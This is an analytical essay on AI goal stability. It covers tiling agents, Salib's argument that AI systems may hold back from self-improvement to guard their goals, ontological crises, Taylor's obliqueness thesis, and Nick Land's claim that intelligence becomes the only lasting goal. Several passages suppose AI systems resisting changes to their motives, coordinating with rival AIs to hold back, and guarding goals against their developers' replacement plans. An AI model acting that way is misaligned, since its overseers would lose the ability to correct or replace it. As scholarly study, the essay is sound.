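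*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. For example, an agent might act only after proving that the action is safe, and want to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check all the successor's proofs in advance, so it needs to establish in general that any action the successor can prove safe is in fact safe.

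If both agents use the same system of proof, this principle conflicts with Löb's theorem, a result in logic. A consistent system of this kind can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. If it could prove that statement for every P, it could prove anything, including that 1 equals 2. The agent can avoid the contradiction by giving its successor a weaker system of proof, but then each generation's system has to be weaker than the last.

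Trusting the successor without proof also causes problems. Suppose an agent needs to press a button at some point and trusts its future self to do it. It can put the job off until tomorrow, when it will reason the same way, so it may never press the button.

Armstrong noticed that an agent that reasons with probabilities does not face Löb's obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to sketch proofs that certain agents would have no incentive to modify themselves. The proofs require the world to be "fair", meaning that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. This assumption excludes Bostrom's case of an agent that changes its goal because others can see what the goal is.

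An agent can also fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses a red or green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If q is the probability it gives to choosing green on the other occasion, its expected payoff is 10q dollars for green and 5(1 − q) dollars for red. An agent that starts out with q below 1/3 will choose red both times and get $5, even though it could have had $10. It would therefore have a reason to change how it makes decisions.

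An agent can avoid this by planning its responses to every possible situation at once, but Demski and colleagues do not think powerful agents can feasibly be built this way. Their basic proof for an agent that decides as it goes along assumes that such failures never happen, so the agent's trust in itself depends on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They add that theorems of this kind are still a long way from providing a basis for practical advice.

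### Salib's argument against self-improvement

Salib, a law professor, thinks that many AI systems would be unwilling to improve themselves because it is difficult to pass on a goal. People worry that a more capable AI system might have different goals from theirs and fight them for resources. A system deciding whether to build a smarter successor has the same reasons to worry.

An AI can copy the *objective function*, the formula that scored its behaviour during training. This may be less of an advantage over humans than it seems, because the AI may have learned a different goal from the one in the formula. Suppose AI1 earned rewards for making paperclips, did so by bending metal, and came to value bending metal for its own sake. It then uses the same formula to train a more capable system, AI2, which discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. AI2 makes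 more paperclips, but it doesn't share AI1's goal of bending metal, so AI1 has created a powerful rival.

Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI system to open chests, each of which used up one key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so it was worth collecting every key. When the researchers put the system in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key. AI1 also couldn't simply copy its learned goal into AI2, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

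Salib argues that once an agent's goals have changed, it will want to keep the new ones, just as Gandhi would not look for the antidote if he had taken the pill. Salib is replying to the possible objection that an agent that modifies itself remains the same agent, and can change back if its goals start to drift.

Whether a system holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and passing its goals on to a successor. A system that can improve itself before it recognises the risk will go ahead. Salib expects recognising the risk to be the easiest and passing on goals the hardest. He therefore predicts that, if the AI systems had their way, progress would pause at roughly human level until they had worked out how to pass on their goals.

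*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a web page that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the opposite view. It argues that AI systems will probably improve themselves once they can, since being smarter helps with nearly any goal, but that they will do so in ways they would like and we might not. Both sides assume that such a system would judge the change by its present goals, but they disagree about how much it could lose.

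Salib may overestimate the danger to the system. A simple goal may be easier to pass on than human values. A system could also run the same program on faster hardware, which Salib accepts is relatively safe, although he warns that a mind running at a very different speed might develop different priorities. His argument also does not apply to systems that do not care whether their goals survive, such as the coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrote themselves because they were instructed to.

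### When the risk is worth taking

Suppose an agent will achieve 10 units of its goal if it stays as it is. Improving itself will let it achieve 100 units if the goal survives the change, and none otherwise. If the goal survives with probability p, the agent can expect 100p units from improving, so it should improve only if p is greater than 10%. It would accept an 80% chance of losing its goal, because it would still expect 20 units from improving rather than 10 from staying the same.

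That seems to count against Salib's argument, but the agent could also wait. Suppose p is 50% now, and more research would raise it to 90% but reduce whatever the agent eventually achieves by 5%. If full success is worth 100 units, improving now is worth 50 and waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. The agent would wait, as Salib predicts, even though improving immediately is much better than never improving.

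A rival with a different goal makes it harder to wait. Suppose that if only the rival improves, it takes nearly everything and leaves the agent with 1 unit. If both improve, each gets 50 units provided that its own goal survives. An agent that knows its rival will improve anyway should do the same if 50p is greater than 1, so the threshold falls from 10% to 2%. If neither knows what the other will do, the agent's expected results are:

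| Chance that the goal survives | Neither improves | Only the agent improves | Both improve | Only the rival improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 15% | 10 | 15 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 30 | 15 | 1 |

If the chance is 5%, each would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too. At 15%, each does better by improving itself, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. At 30%, both are better off improving themselves.

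Salib thinks AI systems could agree to hold back from self-improvement, and cites work in game theory suggesting they can cooperate more easily than humans. Bostrom's point about promises might help, since each system could make keeping the agreement a final goal and let the other check. But if a system cannot find its goal among billions of parameters, it will struggle to prove to a rival that the goal has changed. The two might do better to monitor each other's chips.

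The rival might also be the company that built the agent. If the company is going to replace it with a more capable model next year, the agent cannot protect its goal just by refusing to improve itself.

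## What happens to a goal when the agent's concepts change

Even an agent that perfectly protects its goal can become unsure what the goal means, because goals depend on concepts and learning changes concepts. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description of the world. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, since an agent's ontology is the set of concepts in which it describes the world and states its goals. The agent has to work out what its old goal means in the new terms before it can plan.

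An agent could avoid such crises by caring only about its own inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximizing a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent want it to change the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. If the agent in his example cared only about the reading on its thermometer, it could raise the reading by holding the thermometer over a candle.

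### Translating the goal

De Blanc would rather translate the goal. He looks for a function φ that maps each state of the agent's new ontology to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states. If U is the agent's utility function over old states, the utility of a new state x is U(φ(x)), averaged over the distribution where there is one. To choose φ, he also looks for a map from the old ontology to the new one, and picks the pair of maps that lets each ontology's model best reproduce the other's predictions about what actions do and what the agent will observe.

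He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It then finds out that there are five. His program matched the cells as follows, and the last column applies the same matching to a different goal:

| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
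| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 1/2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wanted to be at the right end still wants that, which seems correct. An agent that wanted to be in the second cell now also assigns a value of 1/2 to being in the middle, which its old goal did not imply. That number depends on how de Blanc measures similarity between models, and another measure might give a different one.

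De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc, covers only one simple class of models and takes too much computation for large models. In *What's a good ontology?*, srconstantin (2015) calls the method a preliminary attempt and asks which changes to a model should leave its answers unchanged.

### What counts as a paperclip

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses diamond as its example because the amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It describes an agent that wants as much diamond as possible but can only consider universes made of classical atoms. When this agent sees evidence of nuclear physics, it concludes that the evidence comes from a simulation running on an enormous computer made of classical atoms. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation.

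A more sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons. But then it has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The agent's old goal included nothing about neutrons. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People can agree on all the facts about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much to care about the chimpanzee.

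Paperclips are harder to define for an agent that describes the world only in terms of quantum fields. It has no concept of paper, but it has to decide which arrangements of the fields are paperclips. If it defines them by shape, it can make a billion times as many by shrinking each one to a thousandth of the usual length, width and thickness, because each then takes a billionth of the steel. If it decides that a paperclip must be able to hold ten sheets of ordinary paper, the tiny ones don't count. Either definition would work in an office, but a maximizer with a planet's worth of steel would waste nearly all of it by choosing the wrong one.

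The agent could keep its old concepts alongside the new ones, just as an engineer who knows quantum mechanics still thinks about wings when designing an aeroplane. According to the Arbital entry, a realistic agent would probably use such a "multi-level map", but nobody has proposed a formal account of how to reason with one. A commenter on the entry suspects that the problem arises only because the diamond example tempts people to write a definition by hand. An agent that learned what a programmer is from experience could use the same learning process to recognise programmers under a new theory of physics.

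That is a good reply to the worry that the goal will lose its connection to the agent's new concepts. It does not help much with carbon-14, because experience with ordinary carbon does not determine how to treat an unfamiliar isotope. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong contrasts a car painted a slightly different colour, which is obviously still a car, with extreme changes of ontology, where it is unclear how to extend a concept.

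### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks problems like these undermine the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which a goal adds no difficulty beyond its own. She reads it as a claim about the length of the shortest program for an agent:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

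This would be wrong if some goals could reuse concepts that a mind already has. Suppose two goals have descriptions of the same length, but a mind's existing concepts shorten the first by 20 bits and the second by none. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, that mind is about a million times as likely to have the first goal as the second. A defender could answer that 20 extra bits add little difficulty, and that engineers don't pick programs at random. Taylor is more interested in which agents are likely than in which are possible, so the correlation between a mind's concepts and its goals matters to her.

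She also rejects what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge to a point as intelligence grows. Even ideally rational agents could have different utility functions, and could start with different probabilities for claims that nobody can test. Nick Land inspired much of her thinking, and he used the "diagonal" as an image for an alternative to orthogonality. Her own view, the obliqueness thesis, is that growing intelligence changes values without making all minds agree. She denies that a mind divides neatly into values that stay fixed and beliefs that converge on the truth.

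### Inconsistent preferences

Perfect rationality takes far too much computation in a complicated world, so real agents have to approximate it. Taylor expects less intelligent agents to have preferences that no utility function can represent, and more intelligent ones to make their preferences consistent because inconsistency leads to losses. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a dollar for each swap to a drink they prefer. After three swaps they have the drink they started with and are three dollars poorer. To avoid this, they have to give up at least one of the three preferences, and neither the preferences nor intelligence determines which.

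This is a convincing account of how humans might change, and perhaps how AI systems that come out of training with a jumble of goals might too. But it hardly applies to an agent that starts with one simple, consistent goal. A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer can both be perfectly consistent, and even a crude program can rank outcomes by the number of paperclips in them.

Taylor adds that some values require a certain amount of intelligence. An animal that cannot do mathematics will not value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. But the strong orthogonality thesis already allows for this, because the difficulty lies in representing the goal.

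### Exchanging beliefs for values

Taylor's second argument is that an agent's choices do not reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. Suppose an agent has to build either a steel plant or an aluminium plant, and there are two ways the world might be, A and B. Here are two descriptions of the agent:

| | Chance of A | Utility of steel in A, in B | Utility of aluminium in A, in B | Expected utility of steel | Expected utility of aluminium |
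|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 1/2 | 12, 2 | 6, 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Second description | 2/3 | 6, 2 | 3, 10 | 4⅔ | 5⅓ |

The second description doubles the weight of A relative to B, so the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, and halves every utility in A. The two changes cancel out. Each expected utility shrinks to two-thirds of its former size, so the agent still chooses aluminium, and it would make the same choice under both descriptions whatever the options were. In general, if we multiply the weight of each world w by some positive number c(w), we can divide the utilities there by the same number:

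P′(w) = c(w)P(w)/Z and U′(w) = U(w)/c(w)

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In one description, the agent thinks A and B are equally likely and cares equally about both. In the other, it thinks A is more likely but cares less about what happens there. New evidence does not favor either description, because it changes both sets of probabilities in step.

In Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex*, a traveller does not know whether they are in Left World or Right World, which are equally likely. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp worth −0.5 and the right path to a nice village worth 0.5. Going left is therefore worth 0.25 on average, and going right −0.25. Demski plots each event on a graph, with its probability on one axis and its probability times its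 utility on the other, then rotates the graph by 30 degrees. The traveller now seems to think that going left would make the chance of being in Left World about 25% and that going right would make it about 69%, but they still go left.

Demski agrees that this is peculiar. Some axiom systems for rational choice, such as Leonard Savage's, rule out the rotation, though Demski thinks the way they do so is a cheat.

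Taylor argues that intelligence obviously constrains what an agent believes, so if beliefs and values are interchangeable, it probably constrains values too. But intelligence constrains some beliefs much more than others. Intelligent agents will agree about the date of the next eclipse but may never agree about something nobody can test. A defender of orthogonality could say that values and untestable beliefs are both independent of intelligence, and that only testable beliefs converge. The interchangeability of beliefs and values also concerns what an observer can infer from an agent's choices. If a program stores its probabilities in one file and its utilities in another, it has definite probabilities and utilities, even if other combinations would lead to the same behaviour.

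Taylor anticipates the first reply and considers this argument weaker than the one about inconsistent preferences. She doubts that anyone can separate the beliefs that change on reflection from those that do not.

### Claims that nobody can prove

Her reason for doubt comes from logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It runs a betting market in which more and more programs trade on each statement, and a theorem prover settles bets on the statements it can prove or disprove. The market price of a statement serves as its probability.

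Some statements are undecidable, meaning that the theorem prover can never settle them. Their final prices may depend on how the market started, so two such systems might not come to agree. But trading still moves these prices. Suppose a statement trades at 0.7 and its negation at 0.5. Exactly one of them is true, so a program can profit by selling both for 1.2, which pushes the prices towards a total of 1. It is also hard to tell in advance which statements are undecidable. Taylor therefore finds no fixed part of the system that could serve as its values. If designers added a symbol for utility and let the market judge how much utility each outcome has, those judgements would also change with further thought.

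Whether this would be a change of values depends on what the symbol means. Suppose the designers define utility as the number of paperclips that a particular program will print out. The system might revise its estimate from 40 to 60 as it thinks, but it would only be learning the result of a calculation. If the definition doesn't determine an answer, the market has to supply one, and it is reasonable to say that thinking has changed the goal. Taylor points out that MIRI researchers tried for some time to reinterpret logical induction as ordinary updating from a fixed starting point, and failed. Their failure is some evidence for her view, though a fixed starting point may still exist.

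### Imperfect translations

More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and a utility function has to be defined in terms of an ontology. We should therefore expect an agent's intelligence and its utility function to be correlated.

Translating a goal would be easy if a new ontology only added detail to the old one, as when someone discovers that the rooms of a house have cupboards. Taylor thinks changes in physics are more like discovering that the house has extra rooms and that the doors lead to different places. Matching the old floor plan to the new one then requires some distortion. De Blanc chooses a way to measure the distortion and minimises it, but Taylor objects that this choice seems more like a preference than a requirement of rationality. The objection fits the agent in the corridor, whose new partial wish to stand in the middle came from the measure.

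Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* takes the opposite view, that learning what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value. When people accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun, they still expected to see the Sun rise the next morning. Similarly, people can learn that their friends are made of atoms and still care about them just as much.

Other goals are harder to translate into new concepts. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of someone who believes that the Earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. Once they learn that it is round, they might decide to go to the poles, go into space or explore some other frontier. None of these is clearly the correct translation of the original goal.

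In the discussion of Ngo's *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?*, one commenter argues that people who lose faith in God change only their beliefs. A child who comes home expecting cake and finds none still values cake. A former believer could likewise still be someone who would value God if God existed. Another commenter replies with the example of a robot that values only pleasure and learns that nobody in its universe can have experiences. Its values may be intact, but they give it no reason to do anything. An agent in that position would either stop acting or find something new to want.

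Wei Dai suggests that there may be a generic procedure for moving from any ontology to any other. Taylor has looked for a satisfactory one and doubts that it exists, but Dai considers this very weak evidence that the problem has no solution.

### Symmetries that reflection reveals

Finally, Taylor argues that thinking tends to reveal that things we value differently are alike. For example, someone might believe they would not survive having all their atoms replaced, then learn that two atoms of the same kind in the same state are physically identical, and stop caring which ones they have. Taylor observes that people who have thought a lot about such questions more often accept counterintuitive conclusions, including that specks of dust in enough people's eyes would be worse than one person's torture. She claims that intelligence pushes values towards mathematical neatness, but does not try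 to defend the conclusions themselves.

People who enjoy neat theories may be more likely to spend years on such questions, so her observation does not show that thinking caused the change. Even if it did, noticing a symmetry matters only to an agent that cares about treating like things alike. A paperclip maximizer can see that staples, like paperclips, are bent wire that holds paper together and still not want any staples.

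Humans may be different because they are already unsure what they value. Taylor thinks human brains are too messy to contain a set of values that reflection and language don't change. If so, there may be no finished set of human values for a later mind to preserve.

### Extrapolated values and Wei Dai's reply

Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition allows for some of this, since it assumes that human values will change with understanding. An AI system would pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Taylor objects that the proposal treats the extrapolation as easy and its result as well defined. In the discussion of Ngo's post, a defender points out that the system would check whether people's extrapolated values agree and shut down gracefully if they did not. That would prevent a bad result, but it would leave open how to translate the values.

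Dai asks what difference obliqueness makes in practice. To Dai, alignment seems as important as ever as long as mature superintelligences can end up with different values, and we could recognise only some of those values as ours or as what ours should be. Taylor disagrees because she thinks humans have less influence over the result, and that whatever they pass on must be translated. She compares this to steering a boat in a strong current. She would rather look for ways to reduce value drift during modest increases in intelligence than try to secure the whole future.

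Dai and Taylor may be talking about different things. As much is at stake as Dai says if some possible futures are much better than others by our values, and a given amount of steering achieves less, as Taylor says, if the current is strong. Taylor's very rough guess is that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart, where 90 would be orthogonal, though she admits it is unclear what the number measures. One commenter suspects the angle is closer to 60. Taylor's arguments do little to support such a small angle, and if the true one is much larger, steering is worth much more effort.

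### Gillis on minds that bend

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that conceptual change favours some values over others. Humans cope well with large changes in worldview, which Gillis attributes to their lack of a single, fixed utility function. For example, someone who loses their faith thinks about it before breakfast, after an argument and while imagining what a friend would say, and reaches a different conclusion each time. These conclusions can gradually merge because the person's values can shift along the way.

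Gillis infers that a rigid paperclip maximizer could not do the pioneering science it would need to overpower humanity. The goals of a mind flexible enough to do that science would drift, and it might be drawn towards certain values, such as keeping as many options open as possible. It could still be dangerous, but it would probably have stopped wanting paperclips before it took over.

As Gillis states, the argument depends on the human way of coping being the only one. Del Rivo (2024) raises the same issue in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, asking whether one can "lock" an agent's ontology without limiting its ability to learn. But an agent may not have to lock its whole ontology. It could adopt any new physics for making predictions and keep its old concept of a paperclip for judging the results. Gillis also gives protein folding as an example of the science required, and DeepMind's AlphaFold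 has since learned to predict protein structures without any drift in values.

### Ngo on simpler goals

Ngo has set out an argument that goals might become trivial as an agent grows more intelligent. Intelligence involves finding patterns, which let a mind describe the world more compactly. If goals are compressed in the same way, a more intelligent agent will have simpler ones. The simplest may be goals like filling the universe with some tiny pattern, which apply everywhere and add up the value of many small, separate things. Yudkowsky calls such patterns "squiggles". When a commenter asked how often an uncontrolled superintelligence would mainly value them, he guessed about one in four, but said he had not considered the question before that day.

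Ngo's *Value systematization* describes agents replacing their existing values with simpler ones that generalise better. Utilitarians, for example, may start out valuing honesty, dignity and kindness, and come to see them all as ways of promoting welfare. If they then define welfare as pleasure, they may conclude that the best use of matter is to arrange it into whatever small circuit produces the most pleasure.

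One critic replies that a goal's description can get shorter without the goal changing. Suppose an AI system has to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. Later it learns the concept of an even number and describes its goal as picking an even one, but it still accepts the same numbers as before. Ngo answers with the example of reaching the edge of the flat Earth. To keep that goal exactly, someone who knows that the Earth is round would have to maintain a whole imaginary physics in which it is flat, and it would be much simpler to want to go into space instead.

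Another commenter points out that dogs have more complicated goals than single-celled organisms, and humans have more complicated goals than dogs. Intelligence lets an agent want things it could not previously conceive of, so its goals could multiply even as the description of each goal gets shorter.

Ngo also raises objections. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution does not forget what the local animals eat, because working it out again from the theory would take far too long. The theory organises the ranger's knowledge without reducing it, and an agent's goals might likewise become better organised without becoming fewer. Ngo also expects AI systems to resist changes that would harm their present goals, even if resisting makes them somewhat less intelligent.

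A paperclip maximizer would resist a change that led it to make staples. But it would have no such reason to resist a new definition of "paperclip" in cases its old definition didn't settle. For example, the old definition might not settle whether an object shaped like a paperclip but too small to hold paper counts as one. If shape is a simpler test than the ability to hold paper, the agent might adopt it and start making paperclips a thousandth of the usual size.

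## Intelligence as the only goal that lasts: Nick Land's arguments and the replies

Nick Land goes further than Jessica Taylor. He believes growing intelligence changes an agent's values in a particular direction. In his view, the goals agents start with are temporary, and the goal that lasts is intelligence itself.

Land is an English philosopher who wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* describes how tech billionaires and far-right thinkers later took up his vision, which had seemed like fringe raving. Land's arguments about final goals come mostly from short, polemical posts on his blog Xenosystems, so setting them out as premises and conclusions takes some reconstruction.

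### The convergent drives as final goals

Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes the central passage of one of these posts. In it, Land says his opponents believe that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that goals come from outside intelligence, which merely serves them. He points out that even they accept the convergent drives, then claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes".

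In Pollack's everyday example, he has to get a car if he wants to drive to Akron. Most people would say the car is a means of getting to Akron. Land thinks that acquiring means eventually replaces the original goals. He believes this is already happening in the modern economy, where people start out producing what they need, and then growing production becomes a goal in itself. He calls ordinary human priorities "monkey business".

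Land considers intelligence the most important of the drives because a smarter agent is better at surviving, using resources and making itself smarter still. He does not expect such an agent to be kind. If people object that humanity would be doomed, he answers that this expresses a fear and does not make his claim false.

Even if Land is right, wanting more intelligence is not a single goal. One critic points out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, just as there are endless kinds of mathematics to learn. One agent might want to turn a galaxy into computers that study prime numbers, while another wants the same galaxy for computers that study the weather on distant planets. They might go to war over the galaxy even though both want more intelligence.

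### Exaggerated means

Land's argument from nature goes roughly like this:

1. All real purposes arise within nature.
2. Nature has produced final values only by exaggerating instrumental ones.
3. The instrumental values behind all the others are the convergent drives.
4. The convergent drives are therefore the only real purposes.

Pollack accepts that the claim about exaggeration may be true. If there is nothing beyond nature, people care about justice, loyalty and love because caring about them helped their ancestors spread their genes. But he thinks Land cannot know that there is nothing beyond nature, and calls this part of the argument a statement of faith. Pollack thinks only God could supply a purpose higher than the ones people choose. He adds that if Land is right and there is no such purpose, people can choose whatever goals they like, including loving their neighbours, and nothing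 obliges them to maximize intelligence.

Even if every final value began as a means, it doesn't follow that those values are desires for survival, resources or intelligence. A taste for sweetness helped our ancestors find calories, but someone who likes cake usually isn't after the calories and might prefer a cake without any. Friendship helped our ancestors stay alive, but some people have died for their friends.

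Salib's example of an AI system that kept collecting keys it could not use fits Land's account of how final values arise, but keys are as arbitrary a goal as paperclips. Many things are useful, so if final values are exaggerated means, we should expect final values to vary widely.

In a discussion of Land's work, one commenter accepts his account of where human goals came from but draws a different conclusion from it. The commenter argues that if our goals are exaggerated versions of what was evolutionarily useful, they will probably stay exaggerated, and we should get used to it.

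Land's generalisation also describes what nature produced before anyone could design a mind. Engineers are part of nature too, and if one writes a program that ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, the program will have a final value that was never a means to any other goal it had.

A defender of Land offers more direct evidence. He compares a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human, and observes that curiosity and the desire for complexity increase with intelligence. This does seem true of the animals, but they all come from one evolutionary process, in which curiosity could improve survival by helping animals find food and avoid danger. A chess program can beat every human at chess without being curious about anything. The pattern may reflect what made intelligence useful to animals more than what any intelligent agent must want.

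### The will to think

In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi can foresee what the murder pill would do. Land thinks the example avoids the hard case, in which nobody can foresee the result. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also lead him to revise his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't work out the revisions in advance, because doing so takes the intelligence the pill provides. Land calls the desire to take this pill the will to think.

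His case for taking it has four steps:

1. A more intelligent mind is better at solving any problem, including the problem of what to value.
2. Gandhi cannot check that mind's conclusions beforehand, so he must either trust intelligence or trust something else above it.
3. If he gives reasons for trusting something else, he relies on thought to support them, and so has already accepted its authority.
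4. If he refuses without giving reasons, he has stopped thinking, and will lose to those who continue.

Land concludes that it is self-contradictory to trust anything above intelligence, and that nobody can keep it up for long.

The step about giving reasons does not support this conclusion. Someone can use a calculator to work out that they can't afford a better one, and they don't contradict themselves by not buying it. Gandhi can likewise use his intelligence to conclude that the pill is too dangerous. He would be relying on thought without wanting it for its own sake or wanting more of it regardless of the danger.

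Land makes a similar mistake about Pythia, his name for a superior mind, after the priestess at Delphi. He argues that we need such a mind to get whatever we want, and concludes, "Thus, what we really want, is Pythia." This treats the means as the goal, as if Pollack really wanted the car and didn't care about Akron.

It is also unclear what it means for a smarter mind to be better at working out what to value. A brilliant lawyer wins more cases than a mediocre one, but that is no reason to hire her if she may switch sides. If there are moral truths, and a sufficiently intelligent Gandhi would discover them and act on them, he has a strong reason to take the pill. If there are none, the pill may just replace his values with different ones. Land's argument therefore depends on a view about ethics that many supporters of the orthogonality thesis would reject.

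Gandhi can also have evidence about the pill without being able to follow the smarter mind's reasoning. If ten peaceful people have already taken it and eight of them have become murderers, he has reason to worry even if he has no idea what convinced them.

Taylor would take the pill. She thinks that values someone has thought about are obviously better than values they haven't, and that anyone who thinks hard about ethics will change their values anyway. This is reasonable for humans, who are often unsure what they want, but a paperclip maximizer knows what it wants. It might still take the pill for the sake of paperclips, if it expected a smarter version of itself to make more of them on average.

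One critic objects that Land offers only two options. Gandhi could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to subvert his values. He could first work out what it means to preserve a value, or which methods of thinking tend to lead to correct philosophical conclusions. Taylor replies that this thinking would change his values too. The critic answers that it might not, since some people think about the foundations of ethics and decide to keep the values they have. Either way, Gandhi would be thinking more if he did this before swallowing the pill than if he swallowed it immediately.

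The defender with the line-up of animals replies that early humans would have understood almost nothing about our goals or morality, and that we should be glad they did not hold back. We are glad, but we are judging by our own values. Gandhi would also have been glad if he had taken the pill that made him a murderer, because he would then have judged by a murderer's values.

Land treats any argument against the will to think as a use of that will, so it is hard to see what could count against his view. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani complains of a position that "immunizes itself against reasons". If someone simply refuses to think, Land asks which side will win.

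### The selection argument

Land claims that an agent that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will defeat any agent that uses its intelligence for some other goal. The blogger lumpenspace, who draws heavily on Land, develops this claim in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026). He accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that very strange minds are possible. But he argues that we should not expect an AI system that reflects on itself and keeps improving to stay devoted to a narrow goal it happened to pick up in training.

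He therefore separates two claims. *Logical orthogonality* is the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximizer exists somewhere among all possible minds, and he grants it. *Empirical orthogonality* is the claim that arbitrary, narrow goals are a plausible result of realistic training, self-modification and competition. He rejects this one, for reasons that come down to four premises:

1. Advanced agents will improve themselves and compete in complicated environments.
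2. An agent with a narrow goal has to bear costs in order to keep it.
3. An agent whose goals already centre on intelligence, open options and a better understanding of the world avoids these costs.
4. Over a long competition, agents with lower costs win.

He concludes that if agents ultimately converge on any goal, it is the improvement of intelligence. To explain why intelligence should win out over more specific means, he compares it with shells, claws and camouflage. Each of these is a local solution to a local problem, whereas intelligence helps an animal find solutions in any environment.

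lumpenspace lists five burdens that a paperclip maximizer would have to carry:

- It must learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to win.
- It must keep its concept of a paperclip coherent through large changes in ontology.
- It must go on wanting paperclips after discovering that it wants them by accident.
- It must resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive.
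- It must defend its future against rivals that pursue general capability directly.

Any ambitious agent, including one that wants only intelligence, has to spend effort learning physics and fending off rivals. These two burdens therefore can't explain why an agent that wants only intelligence would beat a paperclip maximizer, but the other three might.

Keeping the concept of a paperclip coherent does take some work. lumpenspace calls this work an "alignment tax", because the agent has to keep translating between basic physics and a human-scale idea of bent wire. But a patient paperclip maximizer would hardly need to consult its definition of a paperclip until it started making them. lumpenspace grants that such an agent could treat science and computing power as means, and might behave much like an agent that wanted them for themselves. He doubts that its goal would survive the reflection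 and surprises along the way, but that is an objection about the goal's stability, not about how much it slows the agent down.

The accidental origin of a goal is a problem only for an agent that wants its goals to have a better origin. A commenter on the post says he knows his own values are an accident of evolution and still cares about them. lumpenspace thinks it would be contradictory for an agent to be clever enough to conquer everything and never notice that its goal is a product of training. The commenter expects the agent to notice and not to mind. An agent that loved intelligence could likewise discover that it did so only because such agents had won in the past. If discovering a goal's origin undermines a love of paperclips, it should also undermine a love of intelligence.

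Resisting changes to its motives puts an agent at a disadvantage only if some change would make it more capable but require it to give up its goal of making paperclips. Bostrom's agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal, so that others will trust it, may be an example, but it ends up wanting to keep its promises rather than wanting intelligence. Other changes might lead to other goals, and lumpenspace does not show that they would all lead towards wanting intelligence.

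### How much intelligence competition rewards

Thinking takes energy, so an agent can do too much of it. Suppose an agent has 10 units of energy and spends *n* of them on thinking and the rest on gathering more. In a complicated environment, thinking helps a lot, and each unit spent on gathering brings in 1 + *n*/2 units. In a simple environment, thinking helps only a little, and each unit brings in 1 + *n*/20.

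| Energy spent on thinking | Harvest in the complicated environment | Harvest in the simple environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 18 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 16 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 10 | 2.8 |

Valuing intelligence for its own sake can handicap an agent in competition, just as valuing paperclips can. An agent that wants the largest harvest will spend 4 units on thinking in the complicated environment and nothing in the simple one. An agent that wants to think for its own sake will be tempted to spend more, and if it does, it will gather less than its rivals. It could restrain itself now in order to think more later, but a patient paperclip maximizer would do the same, so it would have no advantage over one.

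In the discussion of his post, lumpenspace answers that intelligence is the ability to think when necessary, not constant thinking. Longer thought or a more detailed picture of the world is a sign of intelligence only if it brings an agent closer to a goal. This definition is sensible, but it creates a problem for Land's thesis. If intelligence is the ability to reach goals, an agent needs a goal, such as survival or a larger harvest, before it can tell whether it has become more intelligent. Survival or power would then be the goal that lasts, and intelligence would be a means to it.

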